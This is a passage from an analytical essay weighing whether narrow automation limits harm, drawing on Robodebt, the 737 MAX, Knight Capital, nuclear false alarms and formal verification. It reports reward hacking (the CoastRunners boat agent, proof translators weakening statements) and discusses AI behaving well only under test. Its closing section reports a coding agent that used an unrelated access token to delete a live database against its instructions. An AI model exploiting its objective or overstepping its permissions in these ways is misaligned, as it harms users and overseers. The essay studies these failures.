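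Each program also applied the same rules to everyone. Drexler expected that when one copy of an AI system made an error, all the others would be corrected too. Robodebt repeated the same fault across many cases, but when the tribunal rejected a debt, Human Services corrected only that person's case and kept averaging other people's incomes.

Appeals were too weak to break this pattern, and the Royal Commission concluded that individual appeals "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so few people could tell what to challenge. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and Human Services did not tell tribunal members about earlier rulings against averaging. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the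 method.

In Michigan, Bauserman sued in September 2015, but the state's Supreme Court did not confirm that he could seek damages until July 2022. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains that the ruling lets people sue the state for most violations of their rights under its constitution. The ruling strengthens future appeals, but it was issued about eight years after the false findings.

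### Were officials to blame, or the software?

Officials arguably did the harm, and the software only carried out their decisions. They proposed an unlawful method, hid it from Cabinet and defended it against critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal in 2015. The other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, in 2017. The Ombudsman's report that year found the system lawful, and ministers cited it for years afterwards. The investigation cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

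People could also apply the bad rule, averaging, by hand. The version of Robodebt that ran in 2015 and early 2016 relied on staff, and it already used averaging far more than before. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before any averaging, but this did little good while the rule stayed the same, and the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts in the following years.

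But automation made the scheme much larger. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff used to review in a year. At the old pace, staff would have reviewed about 88,000 files over the life of the scheme. Even if every review had led to an unlawful debt, that would be about a fifth of the 433,000 people affected. The department could have hired more staff, and eventually did when the online system proved inadequate, but paying for them from the start would have removed much of the expected saving.

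Lower review costs also changed which cases were worth pursuing. Staff had already examined the files with the largest discrepancies, which had probably yielded most of the money people really owed. Robodebt went back to nearly 867,000 further discrepancies from three financial years. As with the Patriot batteries, when a system examines many cases and few are real targets, a larger share of the cases it flags are mistakes.

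Automation also removed staff who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned colleagues that the process could not find all the information needed to calculate a debt properly. Her managers did not stop the process, so more officers like her might not have been enough to prevent the harm. But an officer using the old process could have phoned an employer before sending a bill. The Royal Commission considered the removal of people a key factor in the harm.

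It recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to appeal. It also suggested a public body to audit such systems. An audit can be simple when the error rate is high. If 47.5% of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen findings would all be right is about one in 600.

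The warning from Australia's 2014 test was even clearer, so auditors also need the power to stop the system. One option is a rule that suspends new demands whenever reviewers overturn more than, say, 5% of a random sample. This would delay the recovery of genuine debts, but many of the debts Robodebt pursued were already several years old.

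## Whether these were failures of alignment or ordinary engineering errors

Robodebt's software did what its designers asked, while Knight's router did something nobody at the firm wanted. People who favour narrow AI can accept both accounts and still argue that the disasters had little to do with alignment. They can blame bugs, which engineers know how to look for, and bad management, since better managers would have listened to the warnings.

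Some of these disasters were ordinary engineering errors. In others, a machine followed a rule and produced a result that the person who set the rule did not want, which is also how many alignment problems begin.

### Sorting the cases

Knight Capital's loss is the clearest case of an implementation error. The 737 MAX crashes and Robodebt's false debts came from specification errors, because the software worked as designed. The flash crash came mainly from market interaction, since each program could follow its instructions while their combined trading drove prices down.

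Few of the cases belong entirely to one type.

| Case | Main type of error | What complicates the label |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Implementation | The fault grew with running time, so it mattered only in long operation |
| Patriot, 2003 | Specification | The British Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed |
| Flash crash | Market interaction | The selling program had no minimum price, which was a specification error |
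| Knight Capital | Implementation | Knight also lacked the firm-wide limit on orders that SEC rules required |
| Michigan | Probably specification | Auditors also found programming errors in the penalties |
| Robodebt | Specification | The software sometimes counted the same earnings twice |
| 737 MAX | Specification | A false sensor reading set off both accidents |
| Crypto liquidations | Market interaction | Researchers also criticised the exchanges' rule for closing winning positions |
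| AWS | Implementation | The health checks that removed healthy machines followed a bad design |

### Which specification, and whose intentions?

Whether a failure counts as misalignment or an engineering error can depend on which document is treated as the specification. MCAS met Boeing's design. Under FAA guidance, however, no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe, and by that standard MCAS was a faulty implementation. Robodebt likewise followed the department's design but broke the law that the design was supposed to apply. For judging claim (b), that narrow systems are easier to specify and test, it is most useful to compare each system with the design its programmers received, because this shows whether checking the code against that design could have found the fault.

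Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, examined 55 software incidents, most of them in aerospace, and noted that in all of them the software arguably did what its code told it to do. One was the Patriot system's missed interception in 1991. Prokop classes it as a programming error because a rounding error in the system's timekeeping grew the longer it ran, and a restart would have cleared it. But if the designers had expected crews to restart the system often, the code was good enough for a design that was itself wrong for a long deployment.

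Investigators do not always look far enough back to settle this question. Leveson found that several reports on aerospace accidents blamed the software without examining how it was developed.

A specification error is not always an alignment failure. Robodebt's software helped the officials in charge recover money cheaply, as they intended, and they kept using it after their own test had shown that its figures were usually wrong. An AI perfectly aligned with those officials could have raised the same debts. The flash crash is also a poor example of an alignment failure. The fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and did, and aligning every program with its owner would not have stopped the programs from reacting to one another.

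The 737 MAX is the closest match to an alignment failure. Boeing's engineers wanted the control column to feel right near a stall, and the rule they wrote into the MCAS software achieved this when the sensor worked. Nobody at Boeing wanted the rule to keep operating on a false reading until the aircraft crashed. This gap between the rule and what its designers wanted is the kind that worries alignment researchers, even though MCAS had no intelligence.

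### Where dangerous software errors begin

A narrow task may be easy to describe, but its specification also has to cover broken sensors, unusual users and anything else the system might meet. In 1993 Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a study of 387 errors found during late testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft's software. Lutz classed 209 of them (54%) as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic (Colyer, 2017, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*).

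In about half of the safety-related errors, the software had the right function but the function did not meet its requirements. Lutz traced these apparent implementation errors mainly to developers misunderstanding a requirement or not knowing it existed. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design stage.

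Some of the faults resemble those in the disasters. In one group, the software often didn't check that incoming data were reasonable. Such a check could have stopped the Qantas computers from accepting an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees. In another group, a limit or condition nearly always had the wrong value, as Merrill Lynch's limit of 5 million shares per order did. Of the errors in this second group, 73% were safety-related.

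Lutz's sample came from late tests, by which time programmers had probably removed many simple coding mistakes. That would make requirements look more important than they were in the project as a whole. Prokop's sample differs because its 55 incidents, which date from 1962 to 2023, involved errors that reached software in use. Prokop found that extra code could have prevented 22 of them (40%), including the 737 MAX crashes and Qantas Flight 72. Only ten of the 55 (18%) were traditional programming errors.

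One of the 22 incidents happened in 2007, when F-22 fighters on their first deployment crossed the International Date Line and lost their navigation and communication systems. A requirement to handle the date line would fit in one sentence, but someone had to foresee the need for it. Prokop suggests that testing aircraft the way they will be flown may find such gaps better than writing longer lists of requirements.

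These judgements are subjective, as Prokop acknowledges. With hindsight, extra code could have prevented almost any failure, including Knight's. The two categories also leave out 24 of the incidents, half of which involved wrong data or mistaken commands.

Ordinary commercial software shows a different pattern. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) used AI to help classify 374 defects in industrial software. It traced about 68% to coding and only 26 (7%) to the design stage, which included requirements analysis. Gaps in requirements may be rarer than coding errors but harder to catch, and so more likely to survive until an accident. The samples and categories differ too much to establish this. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), which surveys costly failures, sorts their root causes into faulty code, poor operation, poor integration, excessive complexity and breaches of coding standards.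 It has no separate category for wrong requirements, so they have to be counted under one of these.

Engineers may also be unable to finish a system's specification before release. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that people continue to discover requirements after deployment for many complicated or highly interactive systems, such as spacecraft.

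This evidence weakens claim (b) but doesn't refute it. Engineers have fewer functions to specify for a system with one task, but many dangerous gaps in specifications concern the system's surroundings, which can be complicated even for a single-task system. None of these studies compared narrow systems with general ones. A general system in the same aircraft would face the same broken sensors, and engineers would have to specify more tasks for it, so narrow scope could still be an advantage.

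### Narrow systems that exploit their objective

MCAS had no process for finding situations in which its rule would go wrong, but a system that learns by trial and error may find them, because it tries many actions and repeats whatever scores well.

In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The obvious aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players. It had one task in a simple world, with an objective that was easy to state and measure.

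Williams and Yampolskiy write that a learner of this kind is "simply doing what was specified, and incredibly well". They add that an agent prevented from exploiting its reward will always earn less reward. A developer who watches only the score will therefore see the exploit as an improvement.

A similar gap can arise in software that only labels pictures. Changing a single pixel can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss research that traces such mistakes to patterns that people cannot see in the training images. These patterns help the classifier score well, so it learns a category that differs from the human one.

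*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a more recent case from work by Cornish and colleagues. Kimina is an AI model that translates mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can check. Researchers gave it the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. Kimina's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

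Cornish and colleagues found such silent corrections in every specially trained translator they tested, and the models that translated correct statements best made them most often. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent produced statements that passed the computer's basic checks 89.5% of the time but kept the original meaning only 60.5% of the time, so about a third of the statements that passed meant something else. These results show how a convenient measure could reward such errors, though not that training caused them. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

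Learning can also cause failures that testing misses even when there is no score to exploit. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built industrial controllers that adjusted their own settings as they ran. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how one could work for a long time, suddenly begin to swing back and forth, and then settle again. While conditions were steady, the controller received too little information to keep its settings accurate, so they slowly drifted. The problem appeared only when the controller was running real equipment, so designers could not predict it.

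### What a mathematical proof can settle

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only a sample, because even a ten-byte input has more than 10²⁴ possible values. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. AI can write the proof even if it often makes mistakes, because the checker rejects any invalid attempt (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

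The classic example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof shows that the code does what its specification requires for every input, but the project took experts years. In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that it and its partner Theorem had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

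The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee assumes a particular type of processor and a simplified model of the operating system, and it does not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

Even these limited guarantees can be valuable, as an attack on another verified program suggests. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, which compresses files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had Claude attack it with more than 105 million test runs. The attack found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in the software that runs all programs written in the same language, and another bug in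 a part of lean-zip that no proof covered. *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023) cites similar findings by Fonseca and colleagues, who had earlier found 16 defects in three formally verified systems, all due to wrong assumptions about the software around them.

Of these disasters, the AWS outage is best suited to formal verification. Engineers could have tried to prove that an old plan never replaces a newer one, and the race condition would have made the proof fail. Tolmach and Klaus report that an engineer at Anthropic recently asked Claude to express some of the company's software in formal terms, which led to 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions. At Knight, a proof about the new code would have been true but would not have applied to the server that still ran the old code.

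Robodebt shows why a proof that a program meets its specification cannot settle whether the specification is right. The department could have specified that the program divide each person's yearly income by 26, work out the benefit due on that amount and demand repayment of anything paid above that. Even if the program were proved to do this for every possible income, it would still demand A$5,200 from someone who earned A$26,000 that year, all of it before claiming benefits, and owed nothing.

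A better specification would require that the program never demand more than a person owes. Nobody could have proved that the program met this requirement, because two people with the same yearly income can owe different amounts, and trying to would have exposed the flaw. Formal verification can therefore help find a specification error, but only if somebody thinks to write down the right requirement. The department would also have had to act on the result, and it had already ignored a test that revealed the same flaw.

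Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* proposes proving that people can shut an AI system down. Engineers can already prove such properties for short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend the method to complex ones. A proof of this kind would rule out one dangerous fault, but people would still have to decide when to shut the system down. Knight's staff, for example, spent much of their 45 minutes trying to work out which system was at fault.

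### Software that did not resist correction

None of the systems in these disasters hid what it was doing or resisted shutdown. An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error on the faulty server. MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots had raised it because it was responding to the same false reading each time, and two switches could cut power to the motor it used. AWS turned off its faulty address software worldwide, and Australia ended income averaging by changing a policy. Where there was concealment, people were responsible for it, as when two officials misled other agencies about Robodebt.

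Defenders of narrow AI are therefore right that these disasters are not evidence against claim (c), that a narrow system will not plan against correction. The cases do not support the claim either, because none of the software could plan. The boat-racing agent comes a little closer to testing it, because the agent searched for its own way to score. But it did nothing to hide its circling, which anyone watching the game could see, and it had no information about its developers that would have helped it deceive them.

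Claim (c) also matters for the remedies. Boeing, AWS and Knight could all study a fault that stayed the same while they looked for it. Engineers could reproduce MCAS's behaviour in a simulator, change the software and expect the correction to last. Those methods would be much less reliable for a system that recognised a test and behaved well during it, or looked for a way around each new limit. If narrow scope prevents such behaviour, engineers can still find and fix even very harmful faults with existing methods.

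## How large the harm became, and which features it followed

Engineers could correct most of these faults, but hundreds of people had already died and others had lost billions of dollars. The table compares the main cases. All the systems performed narrow tasks, so scope alone cannot explain why some caused far more harm than others.

| Case | Harm | Time to stop | Tight coupling | Market interaction | Single trusted input | Authority | What ended the harm |
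|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | 28 deaths | Nobody noticed in time | No | No | Yes, its own clock | Fire interceptors | It was a single missile strike |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 deaths | No time after firing | No | No | Largely | Fire interceptors with little human checking | Each error was a single engagement |
| Flash crash | Share indices fell 5–6%, then mostly recovered | 13 minutes until trading paused | Yes | Yes | Partly, trading volume | Sell $4.1 billion of futures at any price | A pause, then returning buyers |
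| Knight Capital | $460 million | 45 minutes | Some | Little | No | Trade without a working limit | Staff stopped the router |
| Michigan | Tens of thousands of false fraud findings | About two years | No | No | Unclear | Penalise people and seize money | Agency reviews reversed findings |
| Robodebt | A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts | Over four years | No | No | Yes, yearly income | Demand and collect money | Legal advice led to a new policy |
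| 737 MAX | 346 deaths | Over four months until the grounding | Yes, within the cockpit | No | Yes, one sensor | Push the nose down repeatedly | Regulators grounded the aircraft |
| Iberian blackout | 8 reported deaths, an estimated 167 in Spain | Up to 16 hours | Yes | No | No | Disconnect power plants | Operators restored the grid |
| Crypto liquidations | $19 billion of positions closed | Hours | Yes | Yes | No | Close customers' positions | Forced selling died down |
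| AWS | Websites and apps failed worldwide | 14 hours | Yes | No | Partly, health checks | Delete addresses and remove machines | Engineers made repairs by hand |

These harms can't be ranked on a single scale because they include deaths, debts and lost internet access. The $19 billion in the crypto row is the size of the positions that exchanges closed, not the amount traders lost.

Speed does not separate the worst cases from the others. The Iberian grid failed in under a minute and Robodebt ran for years, yet both harmed a great many people. Tight coupling spread the damage in markets and infrastructure, but the benefit systems caused widespread harm without it.

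Authority is the only feature in every row of the table. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that cannot change anything will rarely cause a disaster and so would not be included.

### Removing one feature at a time

Another way to compare the features is to estimate how much harm would have remained without one of them. The estimates below come from the investigations and simple arithmetic, and some are much firmer than others.

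| Case | Feature to remove | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | None of those in the table, except trust in a faulty clock | Correct timekeeping could have allowed an interception |
| Patriot, 2003 | Reliance on one doubtful identification | A dependable second source might have saved all three airmen |
| Flash crash | Authority to sell at any price | A minimum price would have interrupted the selling, but the cause of the crash is disputed |
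| Knight Capital | Authority to trade without limit | A $2 million stop would have prevented over 99% of the loss |
| Michigan | Authority to penalise people without a proper hearing | Unclear, since many findings were wrong even where staff may have been involved |
| Robodebt | Reliance on yearly income | Nearly all the unlawful debts would have disappeared |
| 737 MAX | Reliance on one sensor | Both crashes would probably not have happened |
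| Iberian blackout | Coupling through voltage | Simulations suggest that stronger voltage control could have prevented it |
| Crypto liquidations | Market interaction | About a fifth less forced selling on Hyperliquid; unknown elsewhere |
| AWS | Other services' dependence on the database | Most services would have recovered in about 3 hours, not 14 |

A limit on the system's authority or an independent check would most clearly have reduced the harm at Knight, on the 737 MAX and under Robodebt. Looser coupling would have helped more in the AWS and Iberian grid failures.

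The 1991 Patriot failure is an exception to the link between authority and harm. The harm came from the battery's failure to fire, so giving it less authority would not have saved anyone. The crypto crash also fits the pattern poorly, because market interaction added only modestly to the forced selling that researchers could measure.

A weakness of this test is that several changes could each have prevented the same harm. The 737 MAX crashes might not have happened if MCAS had compared two sensors, acted only once or moved the stabiliser less. Anyone who calls one of these changes decisive is partly choosing the most convenient repair.

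Knight's router and MCAS each had a single job, but engineers could have made them safer by narrowing their scope further and removing unneeded functions or conditions. The router still contained a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, and deleting it would have prevented the loss. The first version of MCAS, before Boeing extended it to slower flight, could not have acted on a false angle reading alone.

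### Whether narrow scope set a ceiling

Claim (a) is that narrow scope caps how much damage one failure can do. The disasters all ended, and the deadliest killed 346 people, which might suggest such a cap exists.

Narrow scope limited the kind of direct harm each system could do. Knight's router could lose money but could not crash an aircraft. Scope did not limit the amount of harm in the same way. At its average rate of loss, the router would have lost about $4 billion over a full trading day of six and a half hours, far more than Knight could pay. Robodebt was raising about A$400 million of unlawful debts a year when the government ended it. A 737 MAX crash caused by MCAS could kill only the people on board and anyone the aircraft hit on the ground, but regulators' decision to ground the aircraft determined how many more flights were at risk.

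In each of these cases the harm stopped growing because people stepped in. The best test of claim (a) is therefore a narrow system used where the possible harm is greatest.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

Missile warning systems have a narrow job, which is to detect launches and alert commanders. During the Cold War, American satellites scanned for the heat of rocket motors, and radars then tracked the missiles. Computers at NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, combined the information and sent it to other command posts.

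On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the west coast detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. White House aide William Odom joined the emergency call and heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence" in the system. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom described wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Officers considered alerting more senior officials, but decided against it when no second radar confirmed the track.

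Five weeks later, on 9 November, test data simulating a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live display, which then showed more than 200 incoming missiles launched from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. Officers at other command posts, who also received data directly from the sensors, noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack, and officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

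By then the military had launched ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown reported that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had better access to the facts, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

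A 46-cent computer chip caused the next serious false alarm. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by continuously sending test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. and more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines.

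Officers doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and different command posts saw reports of different attacks. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. When they ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, it produced another false warning, and the crews started their engines again.

NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer looked like warnings, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to check NORAD's warning against the sensors, in most circumstances, before alerting the bombers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that after the 1979 alarm the military also built a separate $16 million test centre to keep test data away from the live system.

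The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites reported five American missiles and its computers rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later told the BBC that he doubted the alert because radar operators had seen no missiles and because it had passed nearly 30 levels of checks so easily (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). Petrov reported a malfunction, although he put the odds that the alert was false at only 50-50. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch.

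Petrov may not have been the last safeguard. Several command centres above his also assessed warnings, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A wrong report from him would have raised the danger but probably would not have led directly to a launch.

### Why nobody launched

None of these computers could launch a missile, and people could check their warnings against other evidence. The Patriot crews of 2003 often lacked such evidence, so their presence gave friendly aircraft less protection.

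The American system also brought in more senior people as an alarm became more serious. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers from January 1979 to June 1980. The officers held another 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a conference with more senior commanders. Nobody had ever called the highest-level conference, which would have included the president. The computers could prompt people to start engines or launch fighters, but those steps were reversible.

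Narrow scope therefore does not explain why the harm stayed at zero. If the same systems had been able to launch missiles automatically, the same false readings could have killed millions of people. Automatic launch would have added only one step to their task of detecting an attack. A state can also choose to automate more of the decision. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could send launch orders to missiles if certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with leaders. It still needed a few people in a bunker to act.

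The reliability of the human safeguards is less certain. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too confident, because officers might have believed the same false warning and gone further if it had come in a crisis or during a Soviet missile test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly warns that errors may one day combine to convince leaders that a false alarm is real.

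Officers also had little time. The National Security Archive quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, about a night when Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about to telephone Carter when his aide reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits a night-time incident because that day's alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

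A handful of successes cannot show that the safeguards were dependable. Suppose each of the four most serious American alarms had a 20% chance of leading to disaster. All four would still have ended safely about 41% of the time:

**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41**

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that more automation in nuclear systems could process warnings faster and give leaders more time to decide. But they also warn that people may defer to a machine in a crisis, and that systems following fixed rules often perform badly in new situations. They expect countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept these risks.

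People with the authority to overrule a machine may hesitate to do so. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, software that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors make the final decision, but many states require them to consult the program, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors afraid of losing their licences have relied heavily on the scores, and some patients in severe pain have struggled to get medicine. The officers who doubted the missile warnings had independent evidence and were free to reject them.

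### Narrow automation that prevents harm

Disasters give a one-sided picture, because narrow automation can also make dangerous work safer. Waymo, for example, estimates that its driverless cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The company puts this reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

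Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study also found a large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, examined about 50 million miles of driverless travel. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At those rates, driverless cars would have about 64 crashes over that distance, and human drivers about 203.

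The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that the results in Austin, Texas, did not match the overall figure. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) notes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to interpret than data for human drivers.

Airliners have relied on narrow automation for much longer. Horowitz and colleagues write that it has made them safer and more reliable. Fatal accidents now happen on well under one airline flight in a million, though this is partly due to better engines, training and air traffic control. The Qantas Flight 72 fault has one known case in 28 million flight hours, or about 3,200 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft.

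These records show that narrow automation can cause less harm than the people or equipment it replaces, but they provide little evidence about the worst possible failure. Waymo's cars share software, so a new fault could affect many of them on the same day, and an average over past miles would not reveal that risk.

### The problem with choosing disasters

The tables contain ten cases, all chosen because they went badly. Nobody has counted the order routers, flight controls and benefit calculators that ran safely over the same years, so the cases cannot show whether narrow systems fail more or less often than general ones.

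Suppose 10 out of 10,000 narrow systems cause a disaster, and 2 out of 50 general systems do. A list of disasters would contain five times as many narrow systems as general ones. But 0.1% of narrow systems would have caused a disaster, compared with 4% of general ones, so a general system would be 40 times as likely to cause one.

The nuclear alarms have the opposite bias. They are famous partly because people kept them from escalating, and if one had started a nuclear war, few people might have survived to study it. So although the alarms are good evidence that authority matters, they are a poor guide to how often human checks succeed.

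By October 2025 the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann used, had recorded more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses since its launch in 2020. The incidents of deliberate misuse involve general-purpose AI more often than specialised systems, which gives some support to the idea that narrow scope limits harm. Hoffmann thinks this is because a model that does many tasks well is easier to misuse for many purposes. Press interest in chatbots and image generators may also explain part of the difference.

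However, the number of incidents does not measure the amount of harm, because an entry may describe one event or a whole series. The database includes COMPAS, a narrow system that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 18,000 people and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Slow harms that never produce a newsworthy event may not appear in the database at all.

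None of the disasters has a matching case in which a general system did the same job with the same authority, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. A general-purpose AI model in charge of Knight's orders might have detected that customers already had their shares and stopped buying. It might instead have made the same trades or lost money in a different way.

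## What this means for AI agents limited to one domain

Organisations now assign AI agents to single jobs, such as maintaining software or renewing prescriptions. These agents often run on general-purpose models. An agent can have a narrow task, narrow abilities or narrow permissions, and one does not imply the others.

| System | Assigned task | Abilities | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Narrow (play Go) | Narrow | Narrow (choose moves) |
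| Knight's order router | Narrow (send orders) | Narrow | Broad (trade without a working limit) |
| A chatbot without tools | Broad | Broad | Narrow (write replies) |
| PocketOS's coding agent | Narrow (fix a fault in a test system) | Broad | Broad (change anything in a hosting account) |

Like Knight's router, most of the software in the earlier disasters had one task, few abilities and a great deal of authority. The coding agent in the last row also had one task, but its broad abilities helped it find permissions that nobody had meant to give it.

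### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder describes the deletion in a post written about 30 hours later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume held the live database,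 and one command deleted it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway says it later recovered the data (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

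The two companies disagree about some details. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that the command had also destroyed the backups. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, although Railway's process for creating tokens did not make that option obvious. He also says that the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate emergency copies elsewhere. They agree that the token covered the whole account and that the command took effect immediately, with no way for the customer to undo it.

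The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the deletion shows that the written rule did not stop it.

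This incident supports the case for narrow AI. A simple program for managing web domains could have held the same token for years without deleting anything, because it couldn't have used the extra access. But a token that worked only for managing domains would also have prevented the deletion, however capable the agent was.

An undo period would have helped. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but commands sent directly by software skipped that delay. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands. A limit on the agent's speed would not have helped, because a single action did all the damage.

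### A disputed deletion and a false police tip

Other reports of agents causing damage are less reliable. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality television series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company had given the agent access to a server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the series from November to 2027.

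Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 investigated the deletion and blamed human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director said a backup had also failed. The editors still had the raw footage and could cut the series again. The case is not an established agent failure, but a working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent deleted it.

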